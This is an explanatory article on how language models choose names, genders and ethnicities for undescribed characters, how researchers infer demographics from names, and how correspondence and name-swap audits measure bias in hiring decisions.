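# The names, genders and ethnicities language models give to characters left undescribed

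## What happens when a model names a character nobody described

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for letters, lessons, computer code and a good deal of fiction. The request a person types, called the prompt, usually leaves gaps. "Write a story about a surgeon", for example, doesn't specify the surgeon's name, gender or ethnicity. The resulting story will almost certainly name a character anyway. When Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models simply for a story, 19,864 of the 20,000 results named a character. A "he" or "she" tends to follow within a sentence or two, and many readers will take the name as a sign of where the surgeon's family comes from, though that inference has its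 own problems.

The surgeon in this prompt is an *unspecified character*, one whose gender, ethnicity and other demographic traits the prompt leaves to the model. Any one answer is fine, because a surgeon can be anyone and, as Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Be Generated?*, an invented person has no true identity for the model to get wrong. But the pattern over many answers can be lopsided, and a reader of one story cannot see it. Hamilton and Mimno could detect a pattern only because they had thousands of stories, and Elias was in 26.5% of them.

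Researchers count the names, genders and ethnicities that models choose mainly because each user sees only a handful of characters, while the same tendency affects all of them. Writing stories is a popular use of these systems. A teacher may ask for a reading passage or a page of word problems, and a company may generate thousands of invented people as stand-ins for survey respondents or as synthetic data (machine-written text used to train other models).

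### From the prompt to the name

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates sampling with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. "All" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08, so over many draws "all" comes up a little under half the time and "that" about once in twelve.

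The surgeon gets a name in the same way. When a first name comes next, thousands are possible, but a few have most of the probability. Suppose the model draws "Helen". Every later calculation takes in that name as part of the text, so "she" becomes far more likely than "he". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a name as a single decision that propagates through the entire story. Gender can also come before the name. If the story opens with a surgeon scrubbing "her" hands, the names that usually go with "her" become more probable.

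The chance of getting a Helen from the prompt is therefore not a number that the model computes at any one point. It is an average over all the openings the model might write before the name:

P(Helen | prompt) = Σ P(opening | prompt) × P(Helen | prompt, opening)

The sum runs over every possible opening, and nobody can list them all. Researchers can instead run the prompt many times under fixed settings and count how often each name, such as Helen, appears. The resulting shares estimate the model's *output distribution*, which is the object of study rather than any one story.

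The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. If a model makes the surgeon a woman exactly half the time, 30 runs can easily give anything from about 32% to 68% women, while 1,000 runs will usually give between 47% and 53%. A name that the model produces 1% of the time will be missing from 30 runs about three times in four, so its absence is very weak evidence that the model never produces it. Zheng and colleagues used 30 runs for each combination of model, place, role and prompt format, then pooled many combinations. Hamilton and Mimno ran each of five wordings 1,000 times on each model.

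### What temperature changes

The best-known setting that affects the draw is *temperature*, usually written τ. Before the scores become probabilities, the software divides each of them by τ. If the score of token i is u_i, then

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At a temperature (τ) of 1, the scores are unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, and a higher one narrows them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from .44 at temperature 1 to .59 at 0.5 and .95 at 0.1. At temperature 10 it falls to .27, close to an even split among the four words. As τ approaches zero, the software takes the top token every time, so the same prompt gives the same text.

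The formula gives odds of exp((u_i − u_j) / τ) between any two tokens, so the token with the higher score is more likely at any positive τ. If Helen has the highest score at a given point in the text, raising the temperature can make Helen rarer there, but it cannot make another name more likely than Helen. Over whole stories the ranking could still change, because temperature also affects which openings come before the name. A moderate rise in temperature also has little effect when the lead is large. A gap of 10 between two scores means odds of roughly 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1, and still about 150 to 1 at temperature 2.

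Whether the gaps are that large depends on how the model was made. Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage but hasn't been trained as an assistant. *Post-training* then teaches it to act as one. Jurafsky and Martin divide this into two stages: instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer that people (usually) marked as the better of two.

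In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested how temperature affects the sameness of stories written by OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used versions of the model saved at successive points in post-training. A judge was given a reference story and two candidates, one of them written by the same version as the reference, and decided which candidate had the closer plot. For the version with only instruction tuning, the judge chose the story by the same version 99.2% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 76.9% at temperature 1.0. Temperature made little difference for the versions that also had preference training. Top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens, had no consistent effect on any version.

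This is evidence about plots, not names, and the judge in that experiment was itself a small model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. Still, it fits an older result from *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models? (2024)*, which tested one model with the bare prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0 and found no clear gain in diversity at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature will probably do less to fix a run of Helens than the textbook arithmetic implies.

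Thennal D K and Hatzel left the base model out of their comparison because it did not write coherent stories and kept exceeding the word limit. That is an awkward gap, since the base model is the natural place to check whether a habit came from the pretraining text or from later training.

Outside researchers can no longer set the temperature of several current commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting and the options that return token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also advises omitting temperature, and some values produce an error. According to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a page of Google's cloud documentation, that model ignores any custom value. Researchers therefore have to measure these models at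 the provider's own setting and estimate the distribution of answers by repeating the prompt many times, which is slow.

### Defaults and learned priors

A model's *default* is whatever it produces most often when the prompt leaves a choice open. A name that appears in 15% of stories is the default if every other name is rarer, just as a name that appears in 90% would be. The default name may not match the default gender. If a model writes about ten surgeons, four of them women called Helen and the other six men with six different names, the default name is Helen but the default gender is male.

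Repeated runs can establish only that a model tends towards such a default with a particular prompt, model version and settings. Some people would call the default a "learned prior", but in statistics a prior is a probability that someone holds before seeing the evidence, so the term makes it sound as though the model had a view about who surgeons are. Training does teach associations between words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence beginning "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to link professors only with male pronouns, but that is different from having an opinion about a workforce. The same model could make the surgeon a woman in nine stories out of ten and, when asked directly, give the correct share of women in the profession. The two prompts would have two output distributions, and neither is the model's real belief.

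Calling the default "learned" can also mislead, if it suggests that the default copies the training text. Hamilton and Mimno found the name Elias about 900 times more often in their model-generated stories than in contemporary novels, and the name was also uncommon in OLMo's training data.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages and found that the recurrent names differ by model and language. Switching on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out working before its answer, did not change the pattern. Zheng and colleagues compared prompts that left out demographics with prompts that required the model to state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without saying what they should be. The results differed by amounts that depended on the model and the trait. A provider or app developer can also place a system prompt,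 a block of instructions, ahead of the user's words without showing it to the user, so the same model may be answering different prompts in two apps. A claim such as "this model makes surgeons women" is therefore incomplete without the prompt wording, language, model version and settings.

### Three questions about ten surgeons

Complaints about the names in machine-written stories may be about any of three things. *Concentration* is how heavily the stories rely on a few names, whatever groups those names suggest. *Composition* is the share of characters who belong to each gender, ethnicity or other group. *Portrayal* is what the characters of each group do and what they are like.

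The figures below are invented. Each row is a set of ten stories about a surgeon, who either leads the operation or assists a senior colleague. In this example, Helen, Susan, Margaret, Alice, Priya and Anjali are women and the others are men. As a simple measure of concentration, the matching pairs column shows how many of the 45 possible pairs among the ten characters share a name.

| Invented set | Names | Matching pairs | Women, men | Women who lead | Men who lead |
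|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | Helen 4, David 3, Priya 2, Kenji 1 | 10 of 45 | 6, 4 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Only concentration changes | Helen, Susan, Margaret, Alice, Priya, Anjali, David, Robert, Peter, Kenji | 0 of 45 | 6, 4 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Only composition changes | David 4, Peter 3, Priya 2, Kenji 1 | 10 of 45 | 2, 8 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 8 |
| Only portrayal changes | Helen 4, David 3, Priya 2, Kenji 1 | 10 of 45 | 6, 4 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

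Using ten different names removes the repetition but leaves the number of women unchanged. Replacing Helen with David, and the original David with Peter, cuts the number of women from six to two, while the names repeat just as much. Composition can also change in one trait but not another. That row has seven conventionally English names, two Indian and one Japanese, the same as the starting set, so a count of ethnicity alone would miss the large change in gender.

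In the last row, the counts of names and groups would both match the starting set. Only reading the stories, or coding them for who leads, would reveal that every man now runs the operation and five of the six women assist. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that their own benchmark measures composition, so a model could match a chosen set of population shares and still write stereotyped characters.

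## How a name is read as a gender or an ethnicity

To count invented surgeons by gender or ethnicity, a researcher has to infer each character's group from the text. A pronoun usually indicates gender, but the only clue to ethnicity is often a name, and sometimes just a first name or a surname. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short stories from five models, and 90.9% of the responses used first names alone. Any figure for the ethnic make-up of those characters depends on how reliably a first name indicates ethnicity.

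### What first names and surnames carry

Parents usually choose a child's first name, drawing on names familiar to people like them at the time. Onomastics, the study of names, therefore treats a first name as evidence of the child's sex, family background, decade of birth and parents' social position, though it is not fully reliable evidence of any of them. Leslie, for instance, was once mainly a man's name in the United States and later became mainly a woman's. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* lists region, historical period and conversion into the Latin alphabet among the factors that can make a first name misleading about gender.

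Names also signal class, which is easier to overlook. Gaddis (2017) reports in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, and DaShawn and Tanisha among those of less educated Black mothers. Replacing Jalen with DaShawn therefore changes the class signal but not the ethnic group.

Surnames pass down through families, so in English they give almost no information about a person's gender or decade of birth, but they can be strong evidence of ancestry. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reports US Census figures in which 94.1% of people with the surname Rodriguez are Hispanic. Lee is much weaker evidence, since people with that surname are 43.8% Asian, 37.3% White, 16.9% Black and 2.0% Hispanic.

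About 91.6% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, but most surnames are a poor guide to whether an American is Black or White. Kozlowski and colleagues trace this to slavery. Enslavers imposed names on the people they held, and relatives who were sold apart often kept those names in the hope of finding one another.

Distinctively Black first names became popular after the 1960s, so a first name is a better clue than a surname to whether someone is Black or White, but it is still a weak one. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state from 1994 to 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did, so a count of distinctively Black names would miss about four-fifths of these children.

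### The estimate and the registers behind it

The usual estimate is the group's share among real people who have the name:

P(group | name) = p(name, group) / p(name)

The estimated probability that someone with a given name belongs to a group is the share of people with that name in a register who belong to the group. If a register lists 1,000 people called Jamal and 734 of them are Black, the estimate is 73.4%, which is the figure Shieh and colleagues use.

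The ethnicity estimated for a name depends on which list of people is used, because the formula reflects each group's size as well as its naming habits. Kozlowski and colleagues took first names from a list of US mortgage applicants who were 82.6% White and 4.2% Black, compared with 66.1% and 12.4% in the Census. They correct for this difference by multiplying each group's count by the ratio of its Census share to its mortgage share. On the original list, 76.7% of people called Doris are White and 13.5% are Black. After the correction, the shares are about 52% and 33%, although the naming habits within each group are unchanged.

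*Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) lists the Social Security Administration's baby names and the 1990 Census files of first names, which are separated by sex, as two common American sources for gender. Few public registers record both first names and ethnicity. The Census Bureau's 2010 file for ethnicity covers 162,253 surnames and more than 90% of the population, but it has no first names. New York's birth data include the mother's race, so Gaddis could calculate that 80% of children called Jamal and 84% of those called Latoya have Black mothers.

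Shieh and colleagues used Florida's voter registration file, in which people report their own race. They count 27,420,716 people with 447,170 different first names. The file combines records from 2017 and 2022, and since Florida has about 22 million residents, many voters must be in it twice. It is closer to the national population than the mortgage list is, with 63.9% of people listed as White, compared with 59.3% in the Census figures the researchers used. Like any voter file, it leaves out children and non-citizens.

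It also has only five groups: White, Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native. It has no category for people with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds, and it combines Pacific Islanders with a much larger Asian group. To fill these gaps, Shieh and colleagues sorted 706,165 living people with Wikipedia entries by country, which gave them 26,738 people for the Middle East and North Africa but only 2,797 for the Pacific. Their estimate for Ahmed (71.2% Middle Eastern or North African) is therefore based on the countries of people notable enough for Wikipedia, unlike their estimate for Jamal, which is based on what Floridians wrote on a form.

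### One label or several fractions

The simplest way to turn these probabilities into a count is to assign each name to the group with the highest share. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists, does this with the Census surname file, so every author called Lee is counted as Asian. A stricter version assigns a label only when the share passes a threshold such as 90%, and drops all other names.

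*Fractional counting* assigns no labels. Each character adds a fraction to every group, in proportion to the real bearers of the name, and the group's total share is the average of those fractions:

p(group) = (1/n) Σ P(group | name_i)

The example below uses ten invented characters: four Sarahs, three Johns, two Marias and one Jamal. Shieh and colleagues publish one share for each name, which is 88.0% White for John, 72.3% Latine (a gender-neutral form of Latino) for Maria and 73.4% Black for Jamal. For Sarah, the paper's main text gives 74.9% White, but its tables give 83.1% and assign 74.9% to the spelling Sara, so the example uses 83.1%.

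| Rule | White | Latine | Black | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Label only above 80% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Label only above 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fractional, published shares only | 5.96 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 1.86 |

The last row is incomplete because the other shares for each name are missing, but the direction of the error is still clear. Even if every Maria who isn't Latina and every Jamal who isn't Black were White, the White total would reach only 6.78, still short of 7. The 80% threshold does worse, because dropping the characters it leaves unlabelled makes the reported cast entirely White.

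Kozlowski and colleagues found the same problem with real names. In the Census surname data, where the true totals are known, every threshold gave too many White people and too few Black people. Suppose 70 of 100 people with some surname are White and 30 are Black. Labelling everyone with that surname White miscounts the 30 Black people, and few surnames produce the opposite error. The researchers then applied a 90% threshold to 1.6 million US-based scientific authors, and every version they tried severely undercounted Black authors. They compared those results with a fractional count of surnames, so this second test shows that the methods disagree, but not that the fractional count is right. The Census result is stronger evidence for their advice against thresholds.

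They also advise using surnames only, because of the skew in the mortgage data. Researchers studying short stories can seldom follow that advice.

Fractional counting can also make a monotonous set of fictional characters look more varied than it is, because it pulls the result towards the mix in the register. If a model calls all of its 1,000 surgeons Sarah, fractional counting gives 831 White surgeons and 169 others. Those 169 people would exist among 1,000 real Sarahs, but in the stories there may be nothing to set them apart, and a reader could go through all 1,000 without meeting a surgeon who seems anything but White. The result is best understood as the make-up of real people who share the characters' names.

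### How accurate the gender tools are

Software for guessing gender from names does well on typical model output. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for story openings about people in 106 occupations and classified the main characters' names with a free package called nomquamgender. The package was right for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers labelled by hand, making about 37 mistakes. They used names rather than pronouns because "she" may not refer to the protagonist in a story with several characters, and because some stories were in the first person.

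The package draws on 36 public datasets that span more than 150 countries and over a century. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) explains that the package has no list of correct answers to learn from. Instead, it estimates a consensus for each name, gives more weight to the datasets that agree best with that consensus, and repeats the process. If most of the datasets have the same flaw, the consensus will have it too.

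Users also choose how much doubt to accept. Chen and colleagues discarded only names with a score between 0.49 and 0.51, so a name at 0.52 counted fully towards one gender. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) describes using the same approach more cautiously, classifying a name only if its uncertainty is below a set limit.

The 98.77% accuracy on these stories does not hold for every kind of name. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial services on 11,999 marathon runners from 137 countries who had reported their own gender. From names alone, NamSor was right for 95.2% of the runners, genderize.io for 92.0% and Gender API for 91.3%. NamSor's error rate was 0.4% for European runners, 12.8% for Asian runners overall and 23.3% for Chinese runners. Many Chinese given names are gender-neutral. Others are used mainly for women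 or mainly for men when written in Chinese characters, but share a spelling in the Latin alphabet.

Counting only confident guesses doesn't solve this, because it leaves too many names unclassified. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's guesses with at least 90% confidence, mistakes among the classified names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but wrong and missing answers together rose to 21.7%. The unclassified names are unlikely to be spread evenly across cultures. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) examined the names of 4.5 million scientists and found that the share a tool could classify at all differed across 23 cultural groups, with a similar pattern for four sources of gender data. In a set of stories, a strict confidence rule could exclude many of the characters with Chinese names from the gender count.

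In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch compared the gender and the race or ethnicity inferred from names with how people described themselves. They surveyed authors in sociology, economics and communication journals, then ran 19,924 scholars' names through four gender tools and four race or ethnicity tools. The tools misclassified some demographic groups more often than others. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) notes that name-based gender tools can never classify a non-binary person correctly, because they return only male or female.

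### What readers perceive

A register describes the people who have a name. A reader of a story has only an impression, and the two can differ.

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 US residents which race or ethnicity they associated with 600 full names, and collected 44,170 judgements. The researchers had picked names that belong mainly to one group. In most cases, at least 90% of the people with each first name or surname were in that group, though for Black names the researchers had to accept 80% for first names and 45% for surnames. Even so, respondents did not agree unanimously on any name. The highest rates of agreement were 93.1% for Thomas Wagner as White, 91% for Wei Li as Asian, 89.1% for Lakisha Jackson as Black, and 87.5% for both Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez as Hispanic.

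Respondents identified the intended group 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% of the time for names from other groups. A character's perceived ethnicity is therefore an average over a particular audience. Gaddis found that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha.

Respondents also rated people with Hispanic names about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names, and they expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and income. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, examined the same problem with data from five studies. So if a model names a struggling student Lakisha, the name alone can't show whether the model associates struggling students with race, poverty or both.

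These surveys are the closest available measure of what readers infer from a name, though they showed names without a story around them. They also suit some characters poorly. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues gave respondents no Middle Eastern option, so anyone judging the name Ahmed would have had to choose "White", "Other" or a less fitting option.

### Names that break the method

Elara is one of the names that current models repeat most, but few real people have it. If a register has no Elaras, the formula divides zero by zero. Mozo Quesada and colleagues checked generated names against civil registers in four languages. They found between 42% and 69% of the names generated with their method for varying names, close to the rate without it. Dropping the rest may mean dropping the names a model uses most. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend giving a missing name the average make-up of the matched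 names, which keeps the overall shares unchanged but assumes that characters called Elara are like the rest on average. Shieh and colleagues matched 99.98% of their characters, but their models date from 2023 and relied on names like Sarah and John.

A method that uses only first names would score Marcus Chen by "Marcus" and ignore "Chen". Kozlowski and colleagues instead average the racial shares for the two names, giving more weight to the more informative one. In their example, Andy Rodriguez, the first name is fairly uninformative, at 53.2% White and 38.8% Asian, while the surname is almost entirely Hispanic. If the weights are the variances of the two sets of shares, the surname gets about 77% of the weight, and the full name comes out roughly 74% Hispanic, 16% White and 9% Asian. An average still misses what the combination of names suggests. In the survey by Crabtree, Kim and colleagues,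 200 of the 600 names paired an English first name with an Asian surname, and respondents thought these people more likely to be citizens than people with two Asian names.

In the Florida file, 47.5% of people named Alex are White, so fractional counting can handle the name's ethnicity. Gender is harder, because a name-based tool must choose male or female or discard the character. Some of the stories collected by Shieh and colleagues call Alex "they", which the researchers count as non-binary. This is also an inference, since a writer may use "they" to leave the gender open. The researchers used a language model to extract names and gendered words, and it often confused singular "they" with plural "they". It found 80.4% of the gender references at first and 97.0% after further training on 150 hand-labelled stories.

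In Shieh and colleagues' tables, Liz is 79.9% Latine while Elizabeth is 75.5% White, probably because most English-speaking women known as Liz register to vote as Elizabeth. Pierre is 67.9% Black and Rohan 60.5% Black, which Florida's large Haitian and Jamaican communities would explain. These shares are correct for Florida, but a reader who meets Pierre in a Paris bakery or Rohan in a Mumbai hospital is unlikely to assume that he is Black.

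The categories do not work outside the United States, and Kozlowski and colleagues say theirs are valid only within the country. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers geographical origin instead, and notes that this does not show the ethnicity people would report for themselves. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* found that the tool identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly, but did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian names and failed to recognise many Latin American names at all.

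### Whether to infer identity from names at all

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) questions linking personal names to demographic traits, on both validity and ethical grounds. Three of its authors are trans and expect that popular tools could not interpret their names. The usual remedy is to ask people directly, which is impossible with a fictional character such as Elara. But a wrong guess about her gender doesn't misgender a real person, so the objection about harm to individuals mostly doesn't apply here. The objection about validity still does, because counting Sarah as a White name repeats the assumption that a Sarah is White, which is false for about one in six of the Sarahs in Florida's file.

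The alternative is to count only what the text states, as the benchmark AP-Bench does. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats an explicit "I am a Hispanic person" in a question to a model as the clear baseline, and a first name as a more natural but stereotype-based substitute.

Counting only explicit statements of gender excludes few stories, because most contain pronouns or words such as "mother", but explicit statements of ethnicity are rare. When Shieh and colleagues searched their 500,000 stories for explicit terms, they found "Native American" in 109, "Inuit" in 13 and "Pacific Islander" in none. The statements that do appear are also a skewed sample, because writers tend to mention a trait when they think it is unexpected. A story may call one doctor Nigerian but not mention that another is White. Counting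 only explicit statements would then miss the default that researchers want to measure.

Asking the model to state each character's ethnicity avoids guesswork, but it changes the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues found that this can change the characters too. For ordinary stories, names remain the main evidence of ethnicity. A fractional count from a named register can't support a claim about any single character, but it is defensible for large sets of characters, especially if a second register or a survey of readers gives a similar answer.

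## Correspondence audits and what they lend to the study of generated names

Researchers who study hiring used names to signal race and sex long before language models wrote stories. In a *correspondence audit*, they send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, and compare the replies. They assign the names at random, so a gap too large for chance must come from the names. Much of the method for counting invented characters comes from these experiments, although they test how employers respond to names rather than which names a model chooses.

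### Two experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers found distinctive first names in Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not perceive as Black.

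Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. That gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks, which is one reason these experiments need thousands of applications.

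Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), ran a much larger version. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, up to eight per job. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other features of the applications.

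Sending so many applications to each company also made it possible to compare companies. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost zero, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A count of invented characters can mislead in the same way. If a model makes every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman, the totals for men and women will still be equal when there are as many surgeons as nurses.

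### Three objections and how researchers answer them

Names also signal class, so employers may be reacting to Lakisha's presumed background and not her race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing names within each race and sex. If class explained the gap, names more common among less educated mothers should have had fewer callbacks. The pattern was the opposite. For example, about 77% of the mothers of girls called Aisha had finished high school, compared with 31% for Latonya, yet Aisha's callback rate was 2.2% and Latonya's was 9.1%. But each woman's name was on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70, and none of the correlations between mothers' education and callback rates was statistically significant.

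A better answer is to choose names that separate race from class. Gaddis gives the example of DaQuan and Jabari. In New York birth records, about 92% of the boys with either name had Black mothers, but 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. An experiment with many such pairs can estimate the effects of race and class separately.

Another objection is that a few names must represent a whole group. Bertrand and Mullainathan used nine first names for each combination of race and sex, and Gaddis found that 37.5% of the correspondence audits he reviewed took their names from that study or from one other published list. Any oddity in those names could recur in many studies. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and combined them with surnames to make about 500 full names. They found no clear differences in contact rates between first names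 within a group. A recent test of language models, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups.

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised the most technical objection. A résumé does not show everything that affects how well someone will do the job. Suppose employers believe that these unseen qualities are equally good on average among Black and White applicants but vary more among Black applicants. An experiment could then find a racial gap even if employers had no racial preference.

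In an invented example, an applicant is good enough if the résumé and the unseen qualities together reach a certain bar. The unseen qualities average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for White applicants and 2 for Black applicants. If every résumé in the experiment is one point below the bar, 16% of White applicants and 31% of Black applicants would reach it. If every résumé is one point above the bar, the figures are 84% and 69%, so the direction of the gap depends on how good the researchers made the résumés.

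Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, developed a correction for experiments that vary the applicants' qualifications. Better qualifications raise callbacks less in the group with more unseen variation, so comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much more that group varies, provided employers value each qualification equally in both groups. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied the correction to ten earlier studies. The evidence of discrimination in housing held up, but just over half of the estimates for hiring fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

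### Name-swap audits of language models

A *name-swap audit* puts a language model in the employer's place. The researcher changes the name in the model's input and compares the answers. This is cheaper than writing to employers, and the résumés can be identical except for the name. A manager who received both would be suspicious, but a model can judge each one in a separate conversation.

Several audits from 2024 found that models disadvantaged minority applicants. According to a review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Haim and colleagues found across 42 prompt templates that models' advice was least favourable for names that suggest Black women. Nghiem and colleagues found that recommendations favoured names that suggest White women in 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* instead examined cases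 where the name belongs to the chatbot's user. Staab and colleagues cite it as evidence that bias is limited in average use.

Even then, the results were mixed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists studies from 2023 and 2024 that found favouritism towards women and minorities, and others with the same basic design that found penalties against minorities. The studies used different models, names and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

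Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, avoided much of that problem by giving the same test to 14 models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues measured among employers. Only the White applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant in 443. Both applicants got the same answer in the other 94%.

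None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The gender preference also reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they did not test this, and only one model in the comparison dates from before 2024.

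Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked it against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For shortlisting job applicants, the 95% interval ran from 0.5 points against Black names to 0.2 points in their favour, which is hard to reconcile with the pro-Black gaps in the other study. Ratings slightly favoured Black names. In lending and emergency care, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study.

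The way the researchers posed the question affected the rankings about as much as the names did. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group. When four candidates had the same profile and different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked directly what such a request was for, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked candidates equal when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties between names may not mean that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among profiles of different quality.

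Bias can still appear in longer answers. Staab and colleagues searched for everyday questions that lead models to treat groups differently, and found some for every model they tested, though GPT-5 showed the least bias. In one example, Grok 4 proposed giving a male company founder 40% of the shares but a female founder an equal third. The question stated the founder's sex rather than implying it through a name. Because they selected questions that produced biased answers, their results do not show how common such answers are.

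The racial preference in hiring decisions seems to have changed direction. GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names, but tests of newer models find either a small preference for Black names or no measurable preference. There is much less evidence about advice, pay and other open-ended tasks.

### When the name is the result

In a name-swap audit, the researcher supplies the name and measures what the model does with it. In a *generation audit*, the researcher leaves the person undescribed and counts the demographic traits in the model's output, usually starting with the name. The name is the treatment in a name-swap audit and the outcome in a generation audit. In symbols, the first compares

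P(answer | prompt, name A) with P(answer | prompt, name B)

and the second estimates

P(name | prompt).

A model's result on a name-swap audit can't be inferred from its result on a generation audit, or vice versa. A model could give a surgeon's job application the same score whether the applicant is named Helen or David, yet name 95 of every 100 surgeons it invents David. It would pass the name-swap audit and fail a generation audit under any standard that requires a fair number of women. Another model might invent surgeons of every background and still score the same application lower under the name Lakisha than under Emily.

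Gao and colleagues found a racial gap of only 0.61 points in GPT-4o mini's hiring decisions, and no gender gap above 5.8 points in any model they tested. But in the story openings that Chen and colleagues collected from GPT-4o mini, the share of men was on average 21.8 points below their share of the US workforce in the same occupations. The two studies measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a hiring test would have been little help in predicting the pattern in the stories.

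Heckman and Siegelman's objection to correspondence audits does not apply to generated names, because nobody is deciding whether an applicant meets a threshold. The model now chooses the names instead of the researcher, so a small set of names shows how concentrated the model's choices are and is not a flaw in the experiment. Class remains a problem, because the model's choice of name can still reflect race, class or both.

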